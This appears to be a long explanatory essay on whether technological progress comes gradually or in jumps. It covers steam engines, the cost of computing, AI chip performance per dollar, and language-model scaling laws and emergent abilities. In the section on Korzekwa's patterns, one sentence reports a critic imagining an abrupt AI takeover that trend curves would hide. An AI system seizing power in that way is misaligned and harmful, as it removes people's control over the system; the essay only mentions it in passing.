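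| Cornish engines from 1821 to 1844 | 47 to 100 | 2.1x | 25% |

The separate condenser, one of the most famous inventions in history, produced about a fifth of the gain. Smeaton achieved as much by careful adjustment, without any new principle. Small improvements account for at least 46% of the total, or 58% if Watt's refinements count as small. The 20% from the early Cornish engines is hard to divide between Trevithick's invention and the shared improvements, because they overlapped.

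Coal consumption shows a similar pattern. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts reports that Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, Watt's 12.5, high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century 5, and those of the early 20th century 2. Watt's engine accounts for about a third of that fifteenfold improvement, the same share as its two stages have in the table.

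The best Cornish engines improved gradually after 1821, by about 3% a year. Watt's condenser looks more like a jump. Suppose the best duty rose from 5 million in 1712 to 9.45 million in 1772, and Watt's engines reached 18 million by 1777, when he and his partner Matthew Boulton began installing them in Cornwall. The AI Impacts survey's method would then put the condenser about 55 years ahead of an exponential trend, or 110 years ahead of a linear one. But this trend is drawn through only two points, one of them a guess, so it would not have passed the survey's robustness test.

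Nuvolari attributes the rapid progress in Cornwall to information sharing. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so a better engine anywhere in the district could benefit them. Mines hired engineers for one job at a time, and good published results helped an engineer get the next one. Few of these engineers took out patents. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari calculates that Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4% up to 1812 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, a period when its engines led the world.

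The decade after 1800 supports this explanation, because the end of Watt's patent did not by itself restart progress. But high-pressure steam arrived at almost the same time as the *Reporter*, and copper mining was expanding quickly, so the dates can't show how much sharing contributed. The rapid gains lasted until about 1846.

### Macroinventions and microinventions

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, calls a radical new idea without a clear precedent a macroinvention. A microinvention is a small step that improves or adapts an existing technique, or makes it cheaper. Mokyr thinks technological progress needs both, because improvements to existing techniques run into diminishing returns without macroinventions, and most new ideas would remain impractical if microinventions didn't follow.

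An older view gives radical breaks a smaller role. The sociologist S. Colum Gilfillan argued in the 1930s that an invention is an accumulation of small details with no clear beginning or end. The historian Abbott Payson Usher thought individual insight mattered, but that a major invention combined many smaller insights, most of them from other people. The historian David Landes, whom Nuvolari quotes, thought "small anonymous gains" had probably mattered more in the long run than famous inventions.

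Much of the engine's history fits Gilfillan's and Usher's accounts of invention. Before Newcomen, Denis Papin had experimented with a piston driven by condensing steam, and Thomas Savery had sold a steam pump without a piston. Nuvolari describes the Cornish engine as simply a Watt engine run on high-pressure steam. Even the condenser was a change to one part of a machine that was already sixty years old.

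Mokyr's distinction explains how later improvements can depend on an earlier invention, which the shares in the table leave out. Smeaton had already found the best proportions for Newcomen's engine, but no further adjustment could stop the cylinder from cooling on every stroke. That limit was removed by Watt's condenser, which later improvements built on. The table shows when the gains arrived, but not how much efficiency engineers would have lost without any one invention. Without the condenser, that loss could have been much larger than a fifth if later engineers had found no other way to keep the cylinder hot.

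Mokyr also asked why improvement continued for so long. According to Econlib, an online economics encyclopedia, he argued that without advances in the underlying knowledge, the Industrial Revolution would have been a single burst of innovation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025) cites the steam engine as a technology that improved with the help of the science of its time.

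The Cornish engineers don't fit this argument well, because they were ahead of the science. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory of heat to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The best Cornish engines had already passed that figure, so Palmer concluded that the reports had to be wrong. Science did help later. Crafts notes that engineers put much more effort into high-pressure steam after 1850, when a better theory of heat explained why it worked.

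### From mines to mills, railways and ships

Newcomen's engine moved a beam up and down, which could drive a pump but couldn't turn a millstone. Roots of Progress (2024), a newsletter on the history of technology, says that the best way to run an early factory on steam was to pump water back upstream to feed a water wheel. Watt and others then developed engines that turned a shaft smoothly, but steam still wasn't the cheapest choice. In 1830, water wheels and steam engines in Britain still supplied equal amounts of power, with a total of 165,000 horsepower from each source. By 1870, steam supplied about nine times as much power as water.

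Typical steam engines improved decades later than the best Cornish ones, which made little difference to mills at first. Crafts puts the yearly cost of one horsepower of steam in a Manchester textile mill at £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830, although the best duty in Cornwall rose quickly during that period. Mill owners had cheap coal and needed very reliable power, so saving fuel did not justify a more expensive engine. Many engineers outside Cornwall also refused to believe the published results. High pressure became worthwhile in mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s, and the yearly cost per horsepower fell to £8 by 1870.

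Weight was the main obstacle to building a locomotive, and even Watt's engine was too heavy to pull itself along a track. High-pressure steam gave more power from a smaller engine, and the first locomotives appeared in the early 1800s. Steam was harder to use for farm work because heavy machines damaged the soil. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, which kept using horses until petrol tractors arrived.

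A steamship had to carry its own coal, which left less room for cargo. Early ships burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, or 2,400 pounds per horsepower on a ten-day voyage. By 1914, ships needed 1.25 pounds per horsepower per hour, or 300 pounds for the same voyage. A ship crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam power in 1838, but commercial steamships became practical only in the early 1850s, when coal use had halved. In 1870 a steamship could make a profit on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, after further fuel savings and with cheap steel available for hulls, steamships could serve the Far East.

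A steamship could not serve a route profitably until its engines used little enough coal, so each route had its own threshold. Routes differ in length, and steamships took over the short ones decades before the long ones. A technology with many thresholds at different levels can therefore spread gradually, even if each user switches all at once. The transatlantic flight of 1919 looked sudden because the survey's measure had only one threshold.

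### Steam and British economic growth

Steam is a standard example of a general purpose technology, meaning one that has many uses and improves for a long time. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, describes the speed at which new technologies take effect as a classic debate about past industrial revolutions. Crafts estimated it for steam with growth accounting, a method that divides economic growth among its sources. He counted a contribution from having more steam equipment and another from equipment becoming more efficient:

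contribution to growth = (share of national income earned by the equipment × growth in equipment per worker) + savings from greater efficiency, as a share of national income per year

Stationary engines between 1870 and 1910 are an example. Their owners earned 2.2% of national income, and engine power per worker grew by 3.9% a year, which contributed 0.09% a year. Over the same period, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell by £3.90 after inflation. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, the saving was worth about 1.8% of national income, or 0.05% a year over the forty years. The total is 0.14% a year. The table gives Crafts's results for all three uses of steam.

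| Contribution to yearly growth in output per worker | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary engines | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.12% | 0.14% |
| Railways | – | – | 0.16% | 0.26% | 0.07% |
| Steamships | – | – | – | 0.03% | 0.10% |
| All steam | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.20% | 0.41% | 0.31% |

Steam contributed almost nothing to British growth before 1830, more than a century after Newcomen's first engine. Its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, about a hundred years after Watt's patent, but was still smaller than the 0.68% a year that computing and communications technology added in the United States between 1974 and 1990. Crafts concluded that steam never dominated British growth. His figures imply that output per worker grew by about 0.4% a year between 1780 and 1831 and by about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873. Steam would account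 for between a quarter and a half of that acceleration.

Fairly steady growth in the use of stationary engines was enough to produce this delay. Engine power per worker grew by 3.9% to 5.2% a year in all five periods. At first this growth hardly affected the economy, because engines earned only 0.1% of national income. By the last period that share was 22 times as large, so similar growth had a much larger effect. Railways, by contrast, expanded very quickly. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 railway capital was worth 30% of annual national income.

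Growth accounting does not show how fast Britain would have grown without steam. The economist Robert Fogel argued that, without it, investors would have put their money into something else at a normal return, so only the gains in efficiency should count. On that basis, steam's peak contribution falls from 0.41% to 0.21% but stays in the same period. Crafts left out benefits that steam's users did not pay for, such as the larger factories that steadier engines made possible. These probably came mostly after 1850, so including them would strengthen his conclusion about the delay. Because his figures are averages over five long periods, they can't distinguish a break in slope around 1830 from a smooth acceleration.

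### Do major inventions follow a pattern?

Rick Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a post for AI Impacts, lists regularities that he noticed while working on the survey of discontinuities:

- The first version of a technology is almost always of little practical use. The first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication.
- Progress is often faster after a major advance. The greatest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but every six months for more than 15 years after the laser appeared in 1960.
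- Less famous advances usually come shortly before the famous one. In the early 1940s, for example, engineers developed an explosive flash that was far brighter than earlier lamps.
- Experts disagree about what will work until somebody demonstrates it. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed.

Korzekwa presents these as impressions and gives a roughly 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong. Most of his examples began as candidates for the survey, so they share its bias towards sudden inventions. He also gives exceptions. The first nuclear weapons were immediately useful, and computer hardware improved smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology.

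Steam fits some of these patterns better than others. Newcomen's engine had obscure predecessors, and experts disagreed about high-pressure steam for decades. But whether the first version was useless depends on which machine counts as the first. Papin's experiments had little practical value, while many mines soon used Newcomen's engine. Whether early progress was rapid also depends on the starting point. Duty took about sixty years to double after Newcomen's first engine, but only about twenty in Cornwall after 1821.

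Like the commenter who dismissed the survey, one critic of the list objected that such patterns are worthless because people can choose which dates and measures to use. He expected that, even after an abrupt takeover by AI, somebody would draw a curve showing each system as only a slight improvement on the last. He recommended studying physical limits instead, since people could have learned far more about the power of nuclear weapons from measurements of atomic masses than from the history of explosives.

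The objection is a good reason to choose the measure and the dates before looking at the data. Korzekwa did not, so his list is better as a source of hypotheses than as evidence for them. But calculated physical limits are only as reliable as the theory behind them. The engineers who trusted the published trend did better than Palmer, whose calculation relied on the best-known physics of his day and gave a maximum less than half of what Cornish engines achieved within six years.

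Whether the history of steam looks gradual or sudden depends on whether one looks at the idea, engine efficiency or economic growth, and not only on which dates one chooses. The separate condenser was a single new idea. Efficiency jumped when Watt introduced the condenser, and Cornish engineers then raised it gradually for decades. Steam had almost no visible effect on the economy before 1830, but growth then rose and stayed higher. The efficiency figures show no turning point in 1830, and anyone who had judged steam by its economic effect that year would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

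## Computing power: how separate inventions add up to a smooth curve

The best steam engines became about 20 times as efficient in 130 years. The cost of computation has fallen by a factor of several trillion over a similar period. Since 1945 the fall has looked close to a straight line on a logarithmic graph, so computing is the standard example of smooth technological progress. Yet the machines have been built from gears, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors, each a separate invention.

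### From clerks to microprocessors

William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, traces the cost of computation from 1850 to 2006 with data on 253 devices. His unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Nearly all commercial machines before the Second World War could only add, so he compares them by how long an addition took. For machines up to about 1975, he uses a formula that combines memory, word length and the time spent on calculation, input and output. For later machines, he uses benchmarks, including tests that involve playing chess and compressing files.

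Small errors could build up along such a chain of measures. To check for this, a colleague had an ordinary personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By that test the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person. The chained index gave 410 billion, which is very close for so many links. The early data are much weaker. Nordhaus found reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for the same machine differed by as much as a factor of three.

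By 2006 a given amount of computation cost about one seven-trillionth of its 1850 price, after inflation. That is 43 halvings in 156 years, or one every 3.6 years on average, but the pace changed enormously over that time. Nordhaus estimated a separate rate for each period. His rates are logarithmic, so a fall of 69% a year means the cost halves every year.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Time for the cost to halve |
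|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over 100 years |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

The best-fitting date for the break is 1944, although the data can't distinguish it from neighbouring years. The estimated rate of progress before the break is so low that it could be zero, while a different method gives gains of around 3% a year. Under either estimate, the slope changed greatly and lastingly in the 1940s. A second break came around 1985. Even after 1945, progress was more than three times as fast in the fastest decade as in the slowest, and Nordhaus could not establish why progress slowed before 1985.

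Speed also jumped in the 1940s, while the cost of computation changed much less. The median machine of that decade was 94 times as fast as the median machine of 1900 to 1939, but computation on it was only 3.6 times as cheap, because the first electronic computers were expensive as well as fast. The data are thin, so this only weakly supports the argument that measures of value change more smoothly than technical ones.

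The economic effects came late, as they did with steam, and for the same reason. Computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945, compared with 2.3% in 2000.

### Successive S-curves

A popular explanation for the long trend is that one technology has replaced another as the source of growth. According to the blog post *transcending moores law* (2009), any one technology follows an S-shaped curve, while computation in general grows exponentially across a "cascade of S-curves". Sood, James and colleagues (2012) explain the theory behind the S-curve in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. A new technology improves slowly while engineers solve its basic problems. Progress speeds up once the technology attracts researchers and money, then slows again as it approaches its limits or firms turn to an alternative.

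A small calculation shows when such a sequence looks smooth. Suppose each technology's limit is ten times the previous one's, and each technology reaches 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99% of its limit at five-year intervals. A new technology reaches its halfway point every ten years in the first five rows of the table, and every twenty years in the last row.

| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
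| First technology (limit 100) | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second technology (limit 1,000) | 10 | 91 | 500 | 909 | 990 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Third technology (limit 10,000) | 1 | 10 | 99 | 909 | 5,000 | 9,091 | 9,901 |
| Fourth technology (limit 100,000) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 990 | 9,091 | 50,000 |
| Best available | 50 | 91 | 500 | 909 | 5,000 | 9,091 | 50,000 |
| Best available, with a new technology every 20 years | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 | 500 | 909 | 990 |

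If a new technology arrives every ten years, someone who measures the best available machine once a decade will find tenfold growth each time, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Someone who measures every five years will find growth alternating between 1.8x and 5.5x. If a new technology arrives only every twenty years, performance barely changes between years 5 and 15, then rises fivefold in five years. The curve looks smooth when each new technology catches up while the old one is still improving, and when the measurements are far enough apart.

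Growth in this example is exponential because each limit is assumed to be ten times as high as the last, not because the individual curves are S-shaped. If the limits were 100, 200, 300 and so on, the combined curve would be closer to a straight line on an ordinary graph.

Nordhaus's history partly fits the theory. The vacuum-tube machines in his data date from 1942 to 1961, the transistor machines from 1956 to 1979, and the microprocessors from 1971 onwards, so each technology overlapped with the next by several years. The slow decade before 1985 could be the sort of gap shown in the table, when transistor machines had little left to gain and microprocessors were still new. But Nordhaus points out that about three decades of extremely fast progress came from improvements to one basic technology, microprocessors descended from a 1971 Intel chip, so there was no change of technology at that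 level during those decades.

Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then levelled off in the early 2000s because faster chips produced too much heat. Manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip instead. A supporter of the theory can count this lower-level change as one S-curve giving way to another. But if people can always find S-curves by looking in finer detail, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory.

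Sood and colleagues tested models of technological progress on 25 technologies in six markets, including lamps, printers, computer memory and car batteries. They recorded the performance of the best product on sale each year, then hid the last five years of each series and compared how well the models predicted them. Their Step And Wait model, which assumes flat periods between sudden improvements of varying size, predicted better than the S-curve models and steady exponential growth. The choice of data may have favoured this model, since the best product on sale cannot change between launches. Still, the result gives good reason to doubt that individual technologies follow smooth curves.

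The same study bears on Christiano's argument that crowded fields progress in small steps. As the number of rival technologies in a market grew, improvements became smaller, as he would expect, but the waits between them became longer. (The researchers counted technologies, while his argument is about how many groups compete to build the same thing.)

### How random improvements add up

Successive S-curves describe a pattern without giving a mechanism. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, derive a regular trend from random trial and error. They start from a common finding in manufacturing, that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A typical figure is 20%, which means that the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th. This relationship is a power law:

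cost ∝ (cumulative production)^−α

For a 20% fall, α is about 0.32. McNerney and colleagues wanted to explain why costs follow this formula and what determines α.

In their model, a technology consists of components, and its total cost is the sum of theirs. A component can be a physical part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do with a forklift at first and a conveyor belt later. Changing one component also affects any others that depend on it. Each attempt at an improvement has four stages:

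1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the group that a change would affect, which is the component itself and those that depend on it. Call the size of the group d.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the group.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before. Otherwise, go back to the old ones.

The simplest case has a single component whose cost can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. If the present cost is c, a random draw is lower with probability c. A successful draw lands halfway between 0 and c on average, so it saves c/2. Multiplying the probability by the saving gives the expected change per attempt, where t is the number of attempts:

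dc/dt = −c × c/2 = −c²/2

Dividing both sides by −c² shows that 1/c rises by ½ with every attempt. Starting from a cost of 1, this gives

c = 1 ÷ (1 + t/2)

After many attempts the cost is roughly 2/t, so halving it requires doubling the total number of attempts. This derivation is approximate because it treats the average cost as if it were the actual cost every time. The exact average is 1/(1 + t), which falls in the same way but is eventually about half as large.

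The formula gives a smooth curve, but the cost of a single component falls in sudden steps. Each success halves the cost on average, and the next one takes longer to find. The tenth attempt has a one in ten chance of beating all the earlier ones, and the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance. Adding up these chances (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/1000) gives only about seven improvements in a thousand attempts. One component's cost typically differs from the average by as much as the average itself. For the total cost of 100 independent components, the typical difference is only about 10% of the average, because the relative difference shrinks with the square root of the number of components.

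Links between components make progress slower. If a change affects two components, their new costs have to add up to less than the old total, C. When C is below 1, the chance of this is C²/2, and the average saving is C/3, so the expected change is −C³/6 per attempt. With groups of size d, the expected fall is proportional to the cost raised to the power d + 1, which leads to

cost ∝ t^(−1/d)

Halving the cost then takes 2^d times as many attempts in total. That is twice as many for independent components, 8 times as many for groups of three and 16 times as many for groups of four. McNerney and colleagues also include a number γ, which is higher when low costs are rarer, so the exponent becomes 1/(γd). If γd is 3, costs fall by about 20% with each doubling of attempts, which is typical of manufacturing. The number of components in the whole design doesn't affect the long-run rate.

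### When progress comes in pauses and jumps

In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can improve when engineers redesign its own group or another group that includes it. Its best chance of improving comes from the smallest group it belongs to. The component whose smallest group is largest is a bottleneck, and it sets the long-run pace for the whole technology. If one component can change only as part of a group of four, and every other component belongs to some group of two, total cost eventually falls as t^(−1/4) instead of t^(−1/2).

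Suppose this bottleneck costs 0.1 and the other three components in its group now cost almost nothing. A redesign gives all four components new random costs between 0 and 1, and it works only if these add up to less than 0.1, which happens about once in 240,000 attempts. An independent component with the same cost would improve once in ten attempts. But when a redesign of the group works, the four new costs average 0.02 each, so the bottleneck's cost falls by about 80% in one step. The other three components become more expensive for a while, then improve again through their smaller groups.

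McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs with seven components each, running each design 50,000 times. When four components were equally slow, the total cost fell steadily, with small fluctuations. When one component was much slower than the rest, the cost fell in large drops at random times, with long pauses between them. Two runs of the same design could look very different through chance alone. The results for a design with two slow components were in between.

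A technology can therefore progress smoothly or in jumps even if people invent in the same way, because the pattern depends on how many bottlenecks share the remaining cost. It isn't obvious which pattern a computer chip's design should produce. A chip contains a huge number of nearly identical transistors, which suggests steady progress, but one manufacturing process makes them all, so the number of separate steps in that process may matter more. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on how finely a technology is divided. They propose comparing the designs of real technologies with how fast their costs fell, but γ is hard to measure, and the paper does not carry out the test.

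They also acknowledge that real engineers do better than chance, because they know some science and learn from earlier designs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) similarly criticizes this model and the older ones it builds on for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. The omission is serious for computing, because the transistor that replaced the vacuum tube did not come from random changes to it. The model is therefore better suited to progress within a technology than to the switch from one to another.

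### Targets, hindsight and rising effort

Computing may have improved smoothly partly because companies planned for it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a future co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and he later revised the period to two years. Sood and colleagues report that Moore himself thought his "law" led chip companies to invest heavily to reach the predicted performance before their competitors. If companies aim for a published trend, they have reason to work harder when they fall behind it and less reason to get far ahead. But the cost of computation fell by more than 40% a year for two decades before Moore's forecast, so targets can't be the main reason for the rapid progress.

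Hindsight can also make a trend look more regular than it was. Moore's law has several versions, and Sood and colleagues note that doubling every 18 months produces a hundredfold gain in ten years, while doubling every year produces more than a thousandfold. Someone who chooses the version afterwards is likely to find one that fits. Choosing the technologies afterwards has a similar effect, because a graph that runs from the vacuum tube to the transistor to the microprocessor leaves out the alternatives that failed. An observer in 1950 would not have known which technologies to plot next. Nordhaus's series is less affected by this problem because it includes every device for which he could find a price and a measure of performance. But he considers computing's productivity growth far larger than that of any other good or service on record, so computing is a poor guide to how technologies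 usually behave.

Research effort is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In the component model, costs fall steadily with the number of attempts rather than with time. With groups of three components, the total number of attempts would have to grow eightfold every two years to
halve the cost in that time. If the number of attempts per year stayed the same, each halving would take about eight times as long as the last. A straight line over the decades therefore suggests that research effort kept growing.

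That is what happened with computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the growth rate is the same, each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much to it. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on an earlier version of the study, puts the decline in research productivity at about 6.8% a year. At that rate, productivity halves every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort in that time to maintain the growth rate. They found the same combination of rising effort and falling productivity in a wide range of other cases.

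Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the study, objects to the word "harder". It argues that chips are about 32 million times as dense after 25 doublings, so we shouldn't be surprised that the next doubling takes many more people than the first. It also questions why we should expect exponential growth. The objection to the wording is fair, since a researcher today adds far more transistors to a chip than one in the 1970s did, and contributes less only in percentage terms. But it doesn't weaken the finding that the trend has depended on more and more research. If research effort stopped growing, the growth rate would probably fall even if no technology had reached a physical limit, and the same may be true of AI.

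The increase in effort is still much too small for the component model in its simplest form. At 6.8% a year, an 18-fold decline takes about 42 years. In that time, density would double about 21 times at Moore's revised pace, a two-million-fold gain. If components are independent and γ equals 1, that gain would require about two million times as many attempts, but the number of researchers rose only 18-fold. Perhaps faster computers let each researcher try far more ideas, or perhaps knowledge makes the search much more efficient than chance. The model plausibly explains why small improvements add up smoothly, but not why chips improved so quickly.

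### AI chips since 2023

The chips that companies now buy for AI show both the steps and the trend. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* tracks how much computing performance buyers of AI chips got per dollar, on average, in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. That rate is within the range Nordhaus found for the decades after 1945, although he measured completed tasks and Epoch AI uses manufacturers' figures for peak speed.

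The growth was uneven. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year. It then rose by roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier. The first Blackwell chips, which went on sale in late 2024, offered about 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, Nvidia's main chip at the time. The H100 had hardly changed in two years, apart from a small price cut.

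Each buyer who replaced an H100 with a Blackwell chip got the improvement all at once, but it took more than a year to spread through the market, much as steamships took over one route at a time. Blackwell's share of spending was 20% in the last quarter of 2024, 60% in the second quarter of 2025 and 79% at the end of 2025.

Three years of data include only one such change of generation, which is too few to show how regular the pattern is. Epoch AI's figures also use one typical price for most chips, and they count Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which makes them look cheaper than chips sold on the open market. But a longer comparison also gives a rate of about 49% a year. Nvidia's newest chip in the data, the GB300, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did when it came out nine years earlier, in 2016.

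## Training language models: steady error and sudden skills

Cheaper computing has made it practical to train ever larger language models, and their average error falls so regularly with size that researchers can predict it. Particular skills improve less regularly. Models of several sizes may fail at three-digit addition almost every time, and then a larger one built the same way can do it. The same models can show both patterns because the error is an average over a huge number of predictions, and learning to add changes only a few of them.

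### What the scaling law predicts

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that really do come next get higher probabilities. Researchers measure the remaining error as the loss:

loss = average of −log(probability given to the correct token)

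With natural logarithms, the error on a token is 4.6 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and zero if it gave 100%.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. For size, it has the form

loss ∝ N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, cite an earlier measurement of 0.076 for the exponent α. At that rate, doubling the size of a model cuts its loss by about 5%, and a model ten times as large has a loss 16% lower. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The returns are small but very regular.

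The law relates error to inputs, so it doesn't predict how fast AI will improve over time. That depends on how quickly companies increase the inputs. The law also doesn't predict which skills a model will have. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and learning to add cuts the loss on those tokens from 2 to zero, the average loss falls by 0.00002, too little to notice.

Researchers usually forecast a score on a particular task by predicting the loss and then converting it to a score with a second formula, typically an S-shaped curve, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes. But this curve is hard to fit before any model has made progress on the task.

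### Abilities that appeared only in large models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to this gap. Loss had followed regular curves across a more than ten-million-fold range of scale, but scores on some tasks stayed close to chance for much of that range and then rose well above chance. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The table gives some of the paper's examples, with the scale at which each ability appeared.

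| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering truthfully where many people are mistaken | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
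| Telling which sense of a word a sentence uses | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Extrapolating from GPT-3's results on the word-sense test would have led to the wrong conclusion that its design couldn't do the task. GPT-3 did no better than chance at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM, a later model with the same basic design, also failed at 62 billion parameters but passed at 540 billion.

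Better data or training methods can make an ability appear in a smaller model, and Wei and colleagues did not claim that each ability has a fixed threshold.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a task has L steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

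probability that the whole answer is correct = p^L

Their own tests used answers of up to five tokens, but the same formula has a much stronger effect on longer tasks.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of errors in 50 steps | All 5 steps correct | All 50 steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 32.8% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 5 | 59.0% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 77.4% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 95.1% | 60.5% |
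| 99.9% | 0.05 | 99.5% | 95.1% |

If a task needs 50 correct steps, raising the accuracy per step from 80% to 90% halves the number of errors but leaves the success rate close to zero. Raising it from 90% to 99% increases the success rate from 0.5% to about 60%. A test that counts only perfect answers would show almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, while a count of errors would show progress throughout.

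Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even when there is only one step. A model usually gets full marks for a question if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option. With two options, raising that probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a smoothly rising hidden score crossing a threshold, so it is a threshold effect in the same sense as the boats and the islands. On a test with many questions, though, the total score jumps only if many of them cross their thresholds at about the same model size.

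Short tests make the problem worse. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test and looking completely incapable.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, which they asked to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Scores on the longer problems jumped as the models got larger when only exact answers counted, but improved steadily when the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same answers. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. The largest model also had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so even a smooth rise could look like a jump.

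Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the reported cases. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under exact-answer or multiple-choice grading. In the LaMDA family of models, jumps under multiple-choice grading disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also deliberately produced apparent jumps in image classifiers. Classifiers that improved smoothly when graded on one picture at a time seemed to improve suddenly when they had to classify several pictures correctly to get any credit.

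Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's assumption of independent errors is unrealistic. METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, allow a rough check. If the model were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks and 20% of the time on tasks of about 2 hours 20 minutes. METR's fitted curve puts those lengths at about 15 minutes and four hours. The formula is a fair approximation for shorter tasks but underestimates success on longer ones, perhaps because models correct some of their mistakes or because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

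### What the scoring argument leaves unexplained

Scoring rules don't explain why a model's accuracy on individual steps improves as fast as it does. If loss falls with model size as a power law with exponent 0.076, a model 26 times as large has an average loss about 22% lower. If its loss on arithmetic fell by only that much, accuracy per step would rise from 90% to 92%, and success on a 50-step task from 0.5% to 1.6%. For success to jump to 60%, the model would have to improve far faster on the steps of that task than on the average token.

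Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They accepted that exact scoring can hide gradual gains, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss was already falling in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they pointed out that this does not explain why the intermediate steps improve or predict the model size at which the scores will rise.

Some sharp changes also persist under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. Accuracy and two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, all began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level.

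Chance in training can produce jumps too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The results fell into two separate clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. Suppose the chance of landing in the successful cluster rises smoothly with model size, from 10% to 90%. A researcher who trained one model of each size would probably see failures followed by successes, although the average over many models of each size would rise smoothly. Training a very large model repeatedly is expensive, so researchers may see only the result of one training run.

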